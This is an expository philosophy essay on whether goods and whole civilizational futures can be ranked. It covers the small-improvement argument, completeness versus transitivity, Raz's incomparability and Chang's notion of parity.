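# Can whole futures be ranked? Incomparability, parity and the small-improvement argument

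## Comparing goods and comparing whole futures

Value theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what is good and how good things compare. One of its long-running problems is that some pairs of goods, such as a career as an artist and a career as a banker, seem impossible to rank. A newer question, which matters to people who plan for the very long run, is whether the same difficulty arises when comparing entire futures of civilization.

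In one possible future, M, people live on Earth for another million years in many small, varied societies, rich in friendship and art. In another, S, humanity's descendants settle space and build a vast civilization devoted to discovery. Both are good futures. Is M better than S, worse, or equally good? A third future, M+, is the same as M except that it has one more good thing in it, such as another great song cycle, so it is slightly better than M. Philosophers use small improvements like this to test whether two options are equally good. If M and S were equally good, M+ should be better than S, and many people doubt that it is.

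Here, a "future" is a complete course of history from now on, including everything that matters to its value. M and S are therefore two exact histories, which the descriptions above only outline. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), who argue against unrankable outcomes in *Share the Sugar*, also work with detailed outcomes. Their outcomes can be complete possible worlds, and when they compare the artist's life with the banker's, they imagine each as specifically as possible. Otherwise, we might fail to rank two outcomes only because their descriptions leave too much out. For example, "small societies rich in friendship" fits histories with a great deal of cruelty and histories with hardly any, and we shouldn't expect one verdict to hold for all of them.

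### What a ranking requires

The standard relations "better than", "worse than" and "equally good" can all be defined using "at least as good as". M is better than S if M is at least as good as S but S is not at least as good as M. The two are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. The remaining possibility is that neither is at least as good as the other, and most of the controversy is about whether this ever happens.

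In a complete ranking, one of the standard relations holds between every two items. Ordering people by height in millimetres gives a complete ranking. "Is an ancestor of" does not completely rank a family, since neither of two sisters is the other's ancestor and the relation does not rank them as equal either.

Transitivity is a separate property from completeness. Let R be a future in which war destroys most of M's societies within a century and the survivors live on in misery. If M+ is better than M, and M is better than R, then transitivity implies that M+ is better than R, without any direct comparison of the two. A relation can have either property without the other. Ancestry is transitive but incomplete. In rock, paper, scissors, one of any two different throws always beats the other, but the relation isn't transitive, because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, yet rock loses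 to paper.

Larry Temkin, a moral philosopher, has argued that "better than, all things considered" can also run in a circle, in comparisons where populations grow very large while each person's life gets a little worse. The essay *incommensurability and intransitivity in longtermism* by Ben Yeoh uses this point against attempts to put all futures on one scale. This worry differs from the one about M and S, since philosophers debating small improvements mostly keep transitivity and ask whether completeness fails.

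Rankings also differ in how much information they carry. An ordinal ranking puts options in order, and a cardinal ranking also gives the distances between them in some unit. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection she edited on this subject in 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang remarks that one option can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Likewise, someone could be sure that S is better than M and have no idea what it would mean for S to be three times as good.

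Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, propose a meaning for such claims. They call a future a eutopia if it is at least nearly as good as the best that humanity could feasibly reach. Eutopia is more than twice as good as another future exactly when a fair coin toss between eutopia and near-term extinction would be better than having the other future for certain. Gambles with different odds define other ratios. If extinction counts as 0 and eutopia as 1, and a guarantee of M is exactly as good as a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction, then M has a value of 0.6. The method gives a number to a future between extinction and eutopia only if the gamble and the guarantee are equally good at some odds. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that not all reasonable moral views allow quantitative comparisons, but they think a wide variety do.

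### Better in what respect?

A stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, but it can be greater in length or in mass. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang uses this example to argue that every comparison, including a comparison of value, must be made in some respect. Chalk and cheese are proverbially hard to compare, yet cheese tastes better, and apples are worse than oranges at preventing scurvy. Chang calls the respect in which things are compared the "covering consideration" (in her earlier work, the "covering value").

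This point makes the comparison of M and S less mysterious. M may well be better in the depth of its personal ties, and S is surely better in scientific knowledge. The dispute is about which is better overall, from an impersonal standpoint, rather than better for any particular person. "Better" without a qualifier has this sense.

Two futures can be comparable even if they are built around values as different as friendship and discovery. Chang distinguishes abstract values from the particular things that bear them. Consider what happiness and the pleasure of food add to a person's life. A good romantic relationship adds more than a favourite dessert, and the best meal of a lifetime may add more than the happiness of getting birthday greetings from a distant acquaintance. Even if the two values could not be ranked in the abstract, many of their instances could. Similarly, a future with magnificent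 discoveries is easy to compare with one that contains a single lukewarm friendship and little else, whether or not friendship and discovery can be ranked in the abstract. Whether M and S are comparable depends on how much of each good they contain and in what form.

Philosophers call items noncomparable when the respect of comparison does not apply to at least one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of comparing the number four and the color blue for tastiness, when neither is the kind of thing that could have a taste. Chang contrasts such cases with lamps and buildings, which could be tasty but are not. Items that are noncomparable in one respect can often be compared in another. Rotten eggs and the number nine are noncomparable for tastiness, but the number nine is perhaps more pleasant to think about. A sceptic who held that whole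 histories are not the sort of thing that can be good or bad would be calling M and S noncomparable. Those who ask which future is better assume that overall goodness does apply to histories, and the difficulty that interests them arises even if it does.

### Incommensurable and incomparable

Authors use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" in conflicting ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia's usage is the most convenient. M and S are incommensurable if, for whatever reason, neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. They are incomparable if, in addition, no other positive relation holds between them. A positive relation specifies how two things stand to each other, as "better than" does, rather than only ruling something out, as "not better than" does.

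The narrower word, "incomparable", is useful because it is an open question how many positive relations there are. Chang imagines a person who recognises only "better" and "worse". Given two identical bowls of ice cream, this person concludes that neither is more delicious and that they are therefore incomparable. The person has overlooked equality. If people who recognise only "better", "worse" and "equal" have also overlooked a relation, then some incommensurable things are comparable. Chang believes they have, but the two terms can be used without accepting her view.

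Other writers use these terms differently. Chang herself calls two things "incommensurable" when they lack a common unit of measurement. This sense goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no unit measures both the side and the diagonal of a square in whole numbers. Things that are incommensurable in her sense can still be ranked. Joseph Raz, whose work in the 1980s shaped the modern debate, used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. Reiff, a legal and political philosopher, defines incommensurable values as neither more than, less than nor equal to one another, and notes that some theorists reserve that definition for incomparability. Tarsney and colleagues use "incomparable" for what is here called "incommensurable".

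Chang also changed her account of what it takes for a relation to fail. In 1997 she counted two items as incomparable if it was not true that any positive relation held between them, which includes cases where the matter is neither true nor false. In her later chapter she requires that it be false that any such relation holds. The later definition keeps incomparability apart from vagueness, which matters when someone claims that a hard comparison is merely a vague one.

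### Who needs futures to have a ranking

Most people don't need a view on M and S, but the question matters in practice for anyone who, like many longtermists, chooses actions by their expected long-run results. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, roughly define longtermism as the view that changing the long-term future for the better is among the most important moral tasks people have today. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend a stronger thesis, that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today.

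The expected value of an action is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that one policy gives a 60% chance of M and a 40% chance of S, and another gives a 40% chance of M and a 60% chance of S. If M is worth 10 and S is worth 12, the first policy has an expected value of 10.8 and the second has 11.2, so the second is better. If the two values are swapped, the first is better. If M and S cannot be ranked, there are no values to average, so we cannot compare the policies this way.

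Greaves and MacAskill assume as a starting point that we should maximize expected value and that value is total welfare, and they argue that their case still holds under several ways of relaxing both assumptions. If value is total welfare, M and S are easy to compare. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of a hundred trillion future lives for a civilization that stays on Earth for a million years, and a trillion trillion trillion for one that spreads across the Milky Way. If the average life is about equally good in both, S is better, with ten billion trillion times as much welfare. The comparison is harder for those who think that friendship, art or discovery contribute something to a future that a sum of welfare leaves out.

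Some longtermist aims don't require ranking M against S. Efforts to prevent human extinction, for example, can be worthwhile if both are better than extinction. Efforts to steer a surviving civilization towards one kind of future depend more on such rankings, and so does a broader form of longtermism described in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023). The standard case for longtermism concerns a small set of risks. On the broader form, effects on the far future determine the value of our options in all or nearly all choices, and there are many ways to improve that future. The more choices depend on such effects, the more often someone will have to compare one good future with another.

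### Ignorance, missing facts and missing procedures

Someone who reads the descriptions of M and S and cannot say which is better might conclude that we do not know which is better, that no fact makes either one better or the two equal, or that no procedure could choose between them. Their hesitation is compatible with all three claims, but an argument for one may not support the others.

We can be ignorant about which future an action would bring, or about which future is better. Greaves's *Cluelessness* starts from the first kind, observing that most consequences of any action are unpredictable at the time of decision. Complete histories of M and S would remove that ignorance, but we might still be unable to say which was better. The remaining difficulty could be ignorance about value, where one future is better but we lack the insight to see it, as a listener may lack the ear to tell which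 of two fine performances is better.

If no fact settles the comparison, then even a being with perfect knowledge of both histories and perfect judgement could not truthfully call either one better or the two equal. This can happen in more than one way. It may be false that either is better and false that they are equal, in which case M and S are incommensurable. Or it may be indeterminate which relation holds, just as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs he has.

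The claim about procedures is the strongest of the three, and it does not follow from the others. A coin toss can choose between M and S. A rule that ranks futures by how long they last, or by how many people live in them, orders every pair, with ties where the figures match, and a machine with the figures could apply it. But that order might not be an order of goodness. There could also be a fact about which future is better and no usable method for discovering it. Chang holds that a choice between two options is justified only if they are comparable, while her opponents think it is enough that the chosen option is not worse than any other. Both sides can accept that a procedure could pick one of two incommensurable futures, but they disagree about whether anything could justify the pick.

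## The small-improvement argument and the view that some goods cannot be compared

The small-improvement argument is the most discussed reason for thinking that two options are sometimes not equally good even though neither is better than the other. It also casts doubt on the natural view that a coin toss between such options needs no defence.

Joseph Raz's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, concerns a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career, with, say, a somewhat higher salary, would be better than the musical career. Yet the improved legal career does not seem better than the musical one. So the two original careers are not equally good, and none of the standard relations holds between them.

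### The argument step by step

Let A be the legal career, B the musical career, and A+ the legal career with the higher salary. We compare all three in the same respect, how good they are as careers. The argument has four premises:

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A+ is better than A, and A and B are equally good, then A+ is better than B.

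Suppose that A and B are equally good. Then premises 2 and 4 imply that A+ is better than B, which contradicts premise 3. So A and B are not equally good. By premise 1, neither is better than the other, so they are incommensurable, and any ranking that includes both is incomplete.

Premises 1 to 3 are judgments about careers. Premise 4 is a general principle that follows from the transitivity of "at least as good as". Suppose that A+ is better than A and that A and B are equally good. Then A+ is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as B, so A+ is at least as good as B. This makes A+ better than B unless B is also at least as good as A+. But if B were at least as good as A+, then A would be at least as good as A+, because A is at least as good as B. This is impossible because A+ is better than A, so A+ is better than B.

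Lengths behave this way. If two sticks are equally long, any stick a millimetre longer than one of them is also longer than the other. Raz's example suggests that the goodness of careers doesn't behave like length.

Some versions of the argument do not state premise 4 but assume a principle that entails it. Chang's relies on a principle of substitution, on which equally good items can replace each other in any comparison of value. Since A+ is better than A, and B is supposedly as good as A, it follows that A+ is better than B. Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter wrote "A = B" for "A and B are equally good", substituted one letter for the other, and claimed that ordinary logic was enough to derive the contradiction. Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, replies that logic permits such substitutions only when "=" means that A and B are the same thing. A lawyer's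 career and a clarinettist's career are different things, even if they are equally good. The assumption that equally good things are interchangeable in comparisons is therefore a substantial claim about value, and premise 4 follows from it.

The argument needs the judgment that neither career is better, which is a stronger claim than "neither is clearly better" or "I can't tell which is better". Chang compares a corporate lawyer's career with a philosopher's and adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. She asks the reader to fill in the details of each career until it is as plausible as possible that neither is better. But a reader who does this may still hesitate for reasons unrelated to incommensurability. Espinoza (2008) objects in *The small improvement argument* that the hesitation could reflect vagueness in "better than", in which case premises 1 and 3 would be neither true nor false.

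### How an argument about preference became an argument about value

The idea of testing for a tie by slightly improving one option predates its use in moral philosophy. Leonard Savage hinted at it in his 1954 book on the foundations of decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. In 1958 R. Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Savage and Luce were both writing about preferences. If someone is truly indifferent between two options, a small improvement to one should make them prefer it. If it doesn't, they were hesitating rather than indifferent.

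De Sousa (1974), in *The Good and the True*, drew a bolder conclusion from such a test. He imagined a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000, then raised the sum to $1,500 to produce a clear preference. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so by the usual axioms she should also prefer $1,500 to her virtue, and by the same margin. But she doesn't, and her attitude to her virtue is the same for either sum. De Sousa concluded that virtue and the money are incomparable for her.

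A decade later, philosophers were using the pattern to argue about value itself. Derek Parfit (1984) imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, and neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other. If the First Poet and the Novelist were exactly equal, the Second Poet would have to be better than the Novelist, but Parfit thought that the Second Poet need not be. He still took the First Poet and the Novelist to be comparable, though only roughly, an idea close to Chang's later notion of parity. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong advanced the argument in 1985 and Raz in 1986. Philosophers have therefore disagreed about what the pattern shows almost since they began applying it to value.

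Raz called the pattern a "failure of transitivity", as Boot (2008) notes in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*. The relation that fails to be transitive is "neither better nor worse than"; Raz's argument depends on betterness being transitive. A+ is neither better nor worse than B, and B is neither better nor worse than A, yet A+ is better than A. This could not happen if A and B were equal. Katz gives an example in *Incommensurable choices and the problem of moral ignorance*. A buyer who dithers between a Toyota and a Honda seems to be nearly indifferent between them, but would easily choose between that Honda and an identical one selling for a few dollars less. If the buyer were exactly indifferent between the two makes, a discount of a few dollars on the Honda would also settle the choice between the makes.

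### Keeping completeness and giving up transitivity

Raleigh's main objection is that the argument can run in the opposite direction. The reversed argument keeps the same judgments about A, A+ and B but assumes completeness, meaning that one of the standard relations must hold between any two careers. Neither A nor B is better, so they are equally good. A+ is better than A but not better than B. Therefore premise 4 is false, and so "at least as good as" is not transitive. If B is not better than A+ either, completeness makes B exactly as good as both legal careers, even though A+ is better than A.

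This reverse argument is as valid as the standard one. The judgments about careers, completeness and transitivity are jointly inconsistent, but that alone doesn't determine which to give up. We could also reject the judgments. Donald Regan (1989) argued that a fully rational person would never be justified in making all of them, and should say only that she is uncertain how the options compare. Raleigh concludes that the small-improvement argument is a distraction, since it can persuade only people who have already decided, on other grounds, that transitivity is safer than completeness.

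Raleigh thinks transitivity is too contested to be obviously safer than completeness. Some philosophers have offered counterexamples built from long series of options, in which each step seems to be an improvement but the last option seems worse than the first. Others describe cases where the features that matter depend on which pair is being compared. Temkin suggests that value may be "essentially comparative", so that an item has value only relative to a given alternative. If so, the legal career might have one value beside the musical career and another beside a better-paid legal career, and the circle would be less mysterious. The best-known argument for transitivity is that people with intransitive preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves them poorer. That argument assumes completeness, so it can't help us choose between the two principles.

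Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl defend completeness on linguistic grounds. But the economist and game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that it was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, inaccurate as a description of real life and hard to accept even as an ideal. If we have to give up either completeness or transitivity, Raleigh weakly favours keeping transitivity, because it seems more central to what we ordinarily mean by choosing rationally.

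His objection is good against anyone who presents the argument as a free-standing refutation of completeness, but it does less to help someone who hoped to place the two careers on a single scale. If every career had a number for its goodness, with higher numbers for better careers and the same number for equally good ones, then completeness and transitivity would both hold, since both hold for numbers. So anyone who accepts the judgments about A, A+ and B must deny that such a scale exists, whichever principle they give up. If we kept completeness by giving up transitivity, we could still call the legal and musical careers "equally good", but we could no longer infer that whatever is better than one is better than the other, and allowing that inference is much of the point of calling things equal.

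This leaves the judgments themselves as the place where a believer in a scale has to resist.

### Could the improvement be too small to notice?

Someone who believes in a scale might explain the judgments by saying that people are poor at detecting small differences in value. Suppose that A has a value of 0, B has 0.6 and A+ has 1.1, and that a person notices only differences greater than 1. This person sees that A+ is better than A, but sees no difference between A and B, which are 0.6 apart, or between B and A+, which are 0.5 apart. The person will therefore make all the judgments that the small-improvement argument requires, even though A+ is better than B and B is better than A.

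We can test this explanation with larger improvements. If A and B differ by no more than the smallest difference the person can notice, then improving A by more than twice that amount must make it noticeably better than B. Suppose an extra $1,000 in salary makes a legal career noticeably better, and each further $1,000 improves it by as much. A raise of more than $2,000 should then settle the choice between law and music. Few people torn between the two careers would find that it did. Someone who is still torn after a raise of $20,000 is not hesitating merely because of a fixed limit on the differences they can notice.

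This does not rule out a hidden scale. We may be much better at comparing two legal careers than at comparing a legal career with a musical one, just as it is easier to tell which of two sopranos sings better than to compare a soprano with a cellist. The limit would then be wider for unlike things than for like ones. But believers in the scale have to say how wide it is, and the larger the raise that still leaves us hesitating, the more ignorance they must assume. Defenders of incommensurability have the opposite problem. It is easy to doubt that $1,000 makes the legal career better than the musical one, and harder to doubt that a salary ten times as high does. A larger improvement makes their argument stronger if we still judge that the legal career is not better, but we are less likely to judge so.

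Large improvements are better suited to cases where a single option has both very good and very bad features. A scientist might make a great discovery by betraying a close friend. If this career was exactly neutral on the whole, a slightly greater discovery would have made it good. Some people will say that even a far greater discovery would not have made it good, and they might also refuse to call it bad. For them, the career has no place on a scale from bad through neutral to good.

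A career as a lawyer and a career as a clarinettist are both clearly good, and each is better than a wasted life. So we can say something about how they are related even if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Whether that makes them comparable depends on how much comparability requires.

### What people's preferences can show

In a 2016 study, Messerli and Reuter gave people hard cases of this kind to see whether non-philosophers share these judgments. Raleigh reports that, on their results, a significant majority of people would violate transitivity. In the careers case, that would mean calling the legal and musical careers equally good and preferring the better-paid legal career to the original, but not to the musical one.

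This is some evidence that the pattern is not limited to philosophers, but weaker evidence about which principle to give up. A person who thinks that two careers are incomparable, but can answer only "better", "worse" or "equally good", may choose "equally good" as the least misleading answer. The answers will then seem to violate transitivity even if the person really thinks that no ranking exists. Offering a fourth answer, such as "none of these", would help, though people might choose it when they didn't know.

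Much also depends on what a preference is. Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011) counted 30 definitions and ways of measuring preferences. Economists often identify a person's preferences with their choices. This makes the hesitation hard to describe, because someone who must choose between law and music will choose one, and an observer will record a preference or, if the choice varies between occasions, perhaps indifference. If preferences are instead mental states that explain choices, a person can choose law without preferring it. De Sousa's example needs a notion of preference like this, because he is interested in the woman's attitude and not only in what she does.

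Even if most people's preferences were incomplete, the goods themselves might still be commensurable, because people can fail to prefer what is better. Many philosophers analyse "better" in terms of the preferences that it is fitting or rational to have, so that A is better than B if reason requires us to prefer A. An experiment can establish which preferences people have, but not which ones reason requires. Its results are evidence about value only if people's considered judgments are a fairly good guide to it. Philosophers make the same assumption when they rely on their own judgments.

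### Raz's incomparability

Raz treats the pattern as the mark of real incommensurability. On his definition, two options are incommensurable if it is false that "either one is better than the other or they are of equal value". The word "false" rules out an undiscovered ranking, so understanding the legal and musical careers better would not show that one is better than the other. Raz also accepts that some comparisons have no definite answer because language is imprecise, but he treats these as a separate phenomenon. He treats all incommensurable options as incomparable.

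Raz's definition goes beyond what the small-improvement argument can establish. The argument's conclusion is that none of the standard relations holds, which leaves open why none does and whether some further relation holds. To find a deeper reason to believe in incomparability, Raz turned to goods that seem to depend on it.

Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month, and raising the offer by a few thousand dollars would hardly help. Raz thought the indignation has to do with what the choice symbolises. Part of being someone's companion is refusing to treat the relationship as something that has a price. He held that people must believe companionship and money are incommensurable to be capable of certain relationships. A person who puts a price on companionship may live well in many ways, but is not capable of companionship.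 Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability, since the lack of a ranking is part of what makes the good what it is. Raz denied that companionship is worth more than any amount of money, because then everyone who gave up company for a better-paid job far from home would be acting against reason.

The example captures something true about friendship and marriage, but it may not show that companionship and money are incommensurable. Chang objects that Raz's account relies on social conventions, so whether the two are incommensurable appears to depend on which conventions a person takes part in. They might be perfectly commensurable in a society whose marriages did not involve the belief that they are incommensurable. The step from belief to fact is also doubtful. Perhaps nobody can be a true friend while believing that friendship has a price, just as an athlete may need to believe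 in winning to compete well. The belief could be necessary for the good and still be mistaken. A friend can also refuse to think about prices without holding any theory about whether they exist.

Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. She holds, roughly, that something is good if it is rational to value it, and that a judgment comparing two goods has a truth value only if the comparison serves some practical purpose. Sometimes it serves none, because ranking every work of art by its intrinsic worth would be foolish and boring, and on a free Sunday afternoon it makes sense to follow a whim. In other cases the goods play such different roles in our thinking that comparing them directly makes no sense. Anderson argues that someone who could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ordinarily ask what they owe to their mother and to their friend,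 not which of the two has more value overall.

Chang replies that people do sometimes have to make comparisons that Anderson considers pointless, that cases like the free afternoon are few, and that two goods can be comparable without sharing some single property. Anderson's argument may also not establish incomparability in Raz's sense. If a pointless comparison is neither true nor false, then it isn't false that one of the goods is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that "constitutive indeterminacy" would be a better name for Anderson's view.

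### Different values and painful choices

Incomparability is easier to believe in if there are many distinct values. Isaiah Berlin is the usual source for this view, value pluralism. The legal career may offer influence and financial security, and the musical career beauty and a craft, and these may not all reduce to one deeper value. But pluralism alone does not make options incommensurable, as Chang's comparison of a romance with a dessert showed. It may not be necessary either. John Stuart Mill held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and Chang points out that two pleasures might be incomparable because of their qualities even if pleasure is the only good.

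Moral dilemmas also support the view that some goods cannot be compared, though less reliably. Jean-Paul Sartre described a pupil who had to choose between joining the Free French Forces in England and staying at home with his mother, who needed him. Whatever he did, he would fail to do something he seemed obliged to do. Incomparability would explain why nothing resolves the conflict. But some dilemmas have another explanation. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard in a concentration camp forces a mother to decide which of her two children will live, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. Her obligations to the children may be equally strong.

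Even regret at losing the rejected option is poor evidence that two options are incomparable. James Griffin attributes much of this regret to irreplaceability, meaning that what we gain cannot stand in for what we lose. Someone who strongly prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, and takes two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate, may still miss the chocolate, even though the options were comparable and the choice was easy. The small-improvement argument avoids this difficulty because it depends only on whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice, not on how painful the choice feels.

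### Reason and the will

Raz holds that a person choosing between incomparable careers uses reason to determine which options are eligible and the will to choose among them. Suppose that the original legal career, the better-paid one and the musical career are all available. The original legal career is ineligible because the better-paid one is better. The better-paid legal career and the musical one are both eligible, so the person may choose either, and no further reasoning will make one of them the right answer. As Boot explains Raz's view, the choice is arbitrary in the sense that it depends on the person's will, but it is still rationally justified because the chosen option was eligible.

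Something similar happens with exact ties, when a shopper takes one of two identical tins from a shelf. But if one of the tins costs a penny less, the shopper has more reason to take it and no longer has to choose by will. Small changes of this kind do not remove incomparability. If Raz is right, then, people exercise their will in many of the large choices of their lives, and he sees this as an opportunity for them to do more than respond automatically to their reasons.

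Boot accepts that reason leaves the clarinettist's choice open, but thinks Raz is wrong to call her decision fully justified. She can give good reasons for choosing music, but cannot show that they outweigh the reasons for choosing law, so Boot considers her decision only incompletely justified. A defender of Raz could answer that her decision is fully justified as long as no available career was better, and that asking for more assumes that a justified choice must be of the best option or one tied for best.

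Chang's objection is more radical, since she holds that a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. If incomparability is as common as examples like the two careers suggest, many ordinary decisions could not be justified. She accepts the small-improvement argument and agrees that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but she denies that they are incomparable.

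## Ruth Chang's view that unranked goods can be on a par

Chang and Raz both accept the small-improvement argument. To conclude from it that the legal and musical careers are incomparable, we must also assume that comparable things always stand in one of the standard relations. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis. She thinks almost everyone in the debate accepts it without argument, including Raz's opponents who insist that one career must be better or the two equal. She rejects it because she thinks there is a fourth positive relation, being "on a par", which holds between some comparable things when none of the standard relations does.

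Chang still needs the small-improvement argument, so she defends it against the worry that we are merely unsure how the options compare. Suppose you taste a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant jasmine tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. You have tasted both drinks, and you are the authority on how they taste to you, so it is hard to see what you could be ignorant of.

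We have no such authority over which of two careers is better, so Chang offers an argument that does not rely on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. She starts with a legal career that is clearly worse than a certain musical one and raises its salary a dollar at a time until it is clearly better. If the legal career were always worse, better or equally good, a single dollar would at some point change it from worse to equally good or better. Chang finds it hard to believe that a dollar could do this when the careers are so unlike. She concludes that some legal career in the series is neither better nor worse than the musical one, nor equally good. Anyone who believes in an exact but hidden scale has to say that one dollar does make the difference and that we cannot tell which.

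### From Talentlessi to Michelangelo

All this shows only that some goods are incommensurable. To show that some incommensurable goods are still comparable, Chang uses what she calls the Chaining Argument. Her example compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. None of the standard relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo.
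2. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, so Mozart and Talentlessi are comparable.
3. A run of sculptors, most of them imaginary, leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next by a small amount in a single respect of creativity.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the run, he is comparable with that sculptor's neighbours.

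Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi by premise 2. He is then comparable with each successively better sculptor, up to and including Michelangelo, by repeated use of premise 4. Since none of the standard relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo by premise 1, some other positive relation must.

Premise 4 comes from what Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle, which holds that if two very different items are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. In defending it, she argues that two comparable careers have some difference in value, even if it is zero because they are equally good, while two incomparable careers have no difference in value, not even zero. She asks how a tiny change in one respect could take two careers from the first condition to the second.

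Chang restricts the principle to runs that avoid two complications. More of a quality may not improve an item, since one can have too much of a good thing, and a large enough change in the amount of one quality can bring a new value into play.

Chang's doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), gives an example with more ordinary goods. An eccentric millionaire offers you $200 for your favourite old shoes. You judge that neither is better than the other. An offer of $201 would not be better than the shoes either, so the shoes and the $200 are not equally good. But $1,000 would clearly be better than the shoes, so it is comparable with them. If taking away one dollar at a time never makes the money incomparable with the shoes, then $200 is comparable with them too.

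### A difference that favours neither side

The Chaining Argument, if sound, shows that a fourth relation exists but not what it is like. Chang describes it in terms of whether the difference in value between two items favours one of them and whether that difference has any size. If A is better than B, the difference favours A and has some size. If they are equally good, it favours neither and its size is zero. If they are on a par, it has some size but favours neither. Mozart and Michelangelo are creative in very different ways, so the difference between them has some size, but both are creative geniuses, so it favours neither.

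Parity differs from equality. Nothing is on a par with itself, because everything is exactly as good as itself. Two legal careers, one slightly better than the other, can both be on a par with the same musical career, though they could not both be exactly as good as it.

To make a difference without a direction seem less strange, Chang compares it to distance. London is 345 air miles from Glasgow, and Glasgow is equally far from London. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, replies that the analogy fails because distance belongs to the pair of cities, while goodness belongs to each item. If we look for a property that each city has to some degree, such as how far north it lies, then one city has more of it, and the difference has a direction. Carlson also considers whether items on a par might differ in the quality of their value rather than its quantity. He thinks that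 if goods of different quality cannot be ranked by quantity, this looks more like incomparability than a fourth way of comparing them.

Carlson proposes a definition of parity that uses only "better than". Suppose neither a legal career A nor a musical career B is better than the other. Suppose also that A can be improved to a career C that is still not better than B, although anything better than C would be better than B. Carlson's definition then counts A and B as on a par. It also does so if there is a career worse than A that is not worse than B, although anything worse than that career would be worse than B, or if either condition holds with A and B swapped. This makes parity precise without appealing to differences that lack a direction, but Carlson does not argue that any goods are in fact on a par.

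### Rough equality and permissible preference

Other philosophers had already called such goods "roughly equal". Carlson points out that, in one ordinary sense, things are roughly equally good when they are exactly equal or one is slightly better. Rough equality in this sense is not an alternative to the standard relations, because it requires one of them to hold.

Parfit, by contrast, thought that when two things differ greatly in kind, no units measure the difference in their value. Five minutes of ecstasy, for example, could not be precisely 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement. In conversation he sometimes listed six relations, the precise and imprecise forms of "better than", "worse than" and "equally good". On his account, two things are imprecisely equally good if neither is better but some third thing could be better or worse than one of them without being better or worse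 than the other.

In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang argues that one of the relations on Parfit's list is really a fourth relation, beyond better, worse and equally good. Whatever is imprecisely better is simply better. Achieving a lifetime's goal improves a life far more than a gourmet meal does, even though no unit measures how much more. But things that are imprecisely equally good are not equally good, because equality is transitive and Parfit's relation is not. So she thinks that he should accept parity. She also thinks that very different things can sometimes be equally good in the ordinary sense. Coffee with whiskey and coffee with chocolate might be, if enjoyment is so coarse-grained that any improvement to one drink would make it the more enjoyable. We would then need both equality and parity to describe how unlike things compare.

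James Griffin also wrote of "rough equality", and Chang at first took him to mean much the same thing as her "parity". She later suspected that he had in mind some kind of indeterminacy. If so, his view belongs with those that explain hard comparisons by vagueness.

Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity by which attitudes are fitting. One career is better than another if we are required to prefer it, and the two are equally good if we are required to be indifferent. They are on a par if it is permissible to prefer the first and also permissible to prefer the second. In Chang's summary, indifference must also be permissible. One person might prefer music to both the original and the better-paid legal career, while another prefers both legal careers to music. If neither is making a mistake, neither legal career is better than music or equally good. Yet both people prefer the better-paid legal career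 to the original, and if everyone is required to have that preference, the better-paid one is better. The judgments behind the small-improvement argument are then all true.

Rabinowicz's model shows that parity is at least a coherent idea. But Chang points out that the model depends on understanding value in terms of fitting attitudes, an approach many philosophers reject. The model also doesn't settle whether items on a par are comparable. Boot observes that several theorists, including Raz, treat it as a sign of incomparability when we may rationally choose either of two options that are not equally good.

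### Where the chain might break

Boot's main target is the principle behind the chain. He uses two careers that Chang had discussed, and scores them for salary and working environment. Career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for environment, and career B scores 5 and 10. A third career, C, scores 1 and 5, so B is plainly better because it is better in both respects. C's salary score can then be raised one point at a time until C matches A. Once the score passes 5, the improved career is better than B in salary but worse in environment, so comparing them requires weighing one against the other. Whether this can be done is what is in dispute between A and B, so the comparison between B and C tells us little about the one between B and A.

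Chang had already answered a similar objection by restricting the principle to pairs whose comparison involves weighing one respect against another. This causes trouble for her own example, since Talentlessi seems to be worse than Mozart in every respect, so comparing them involves no weighing. Boot then tries starting the series from a career that pays slightly more than B but has a far worse environment. If the extra pay is a few cents, we can ignore it, and again we have weighed nothing. If it is a substantial sum, someone might reasonably choose the better-paid career, so it is no longer obvious that B is better.

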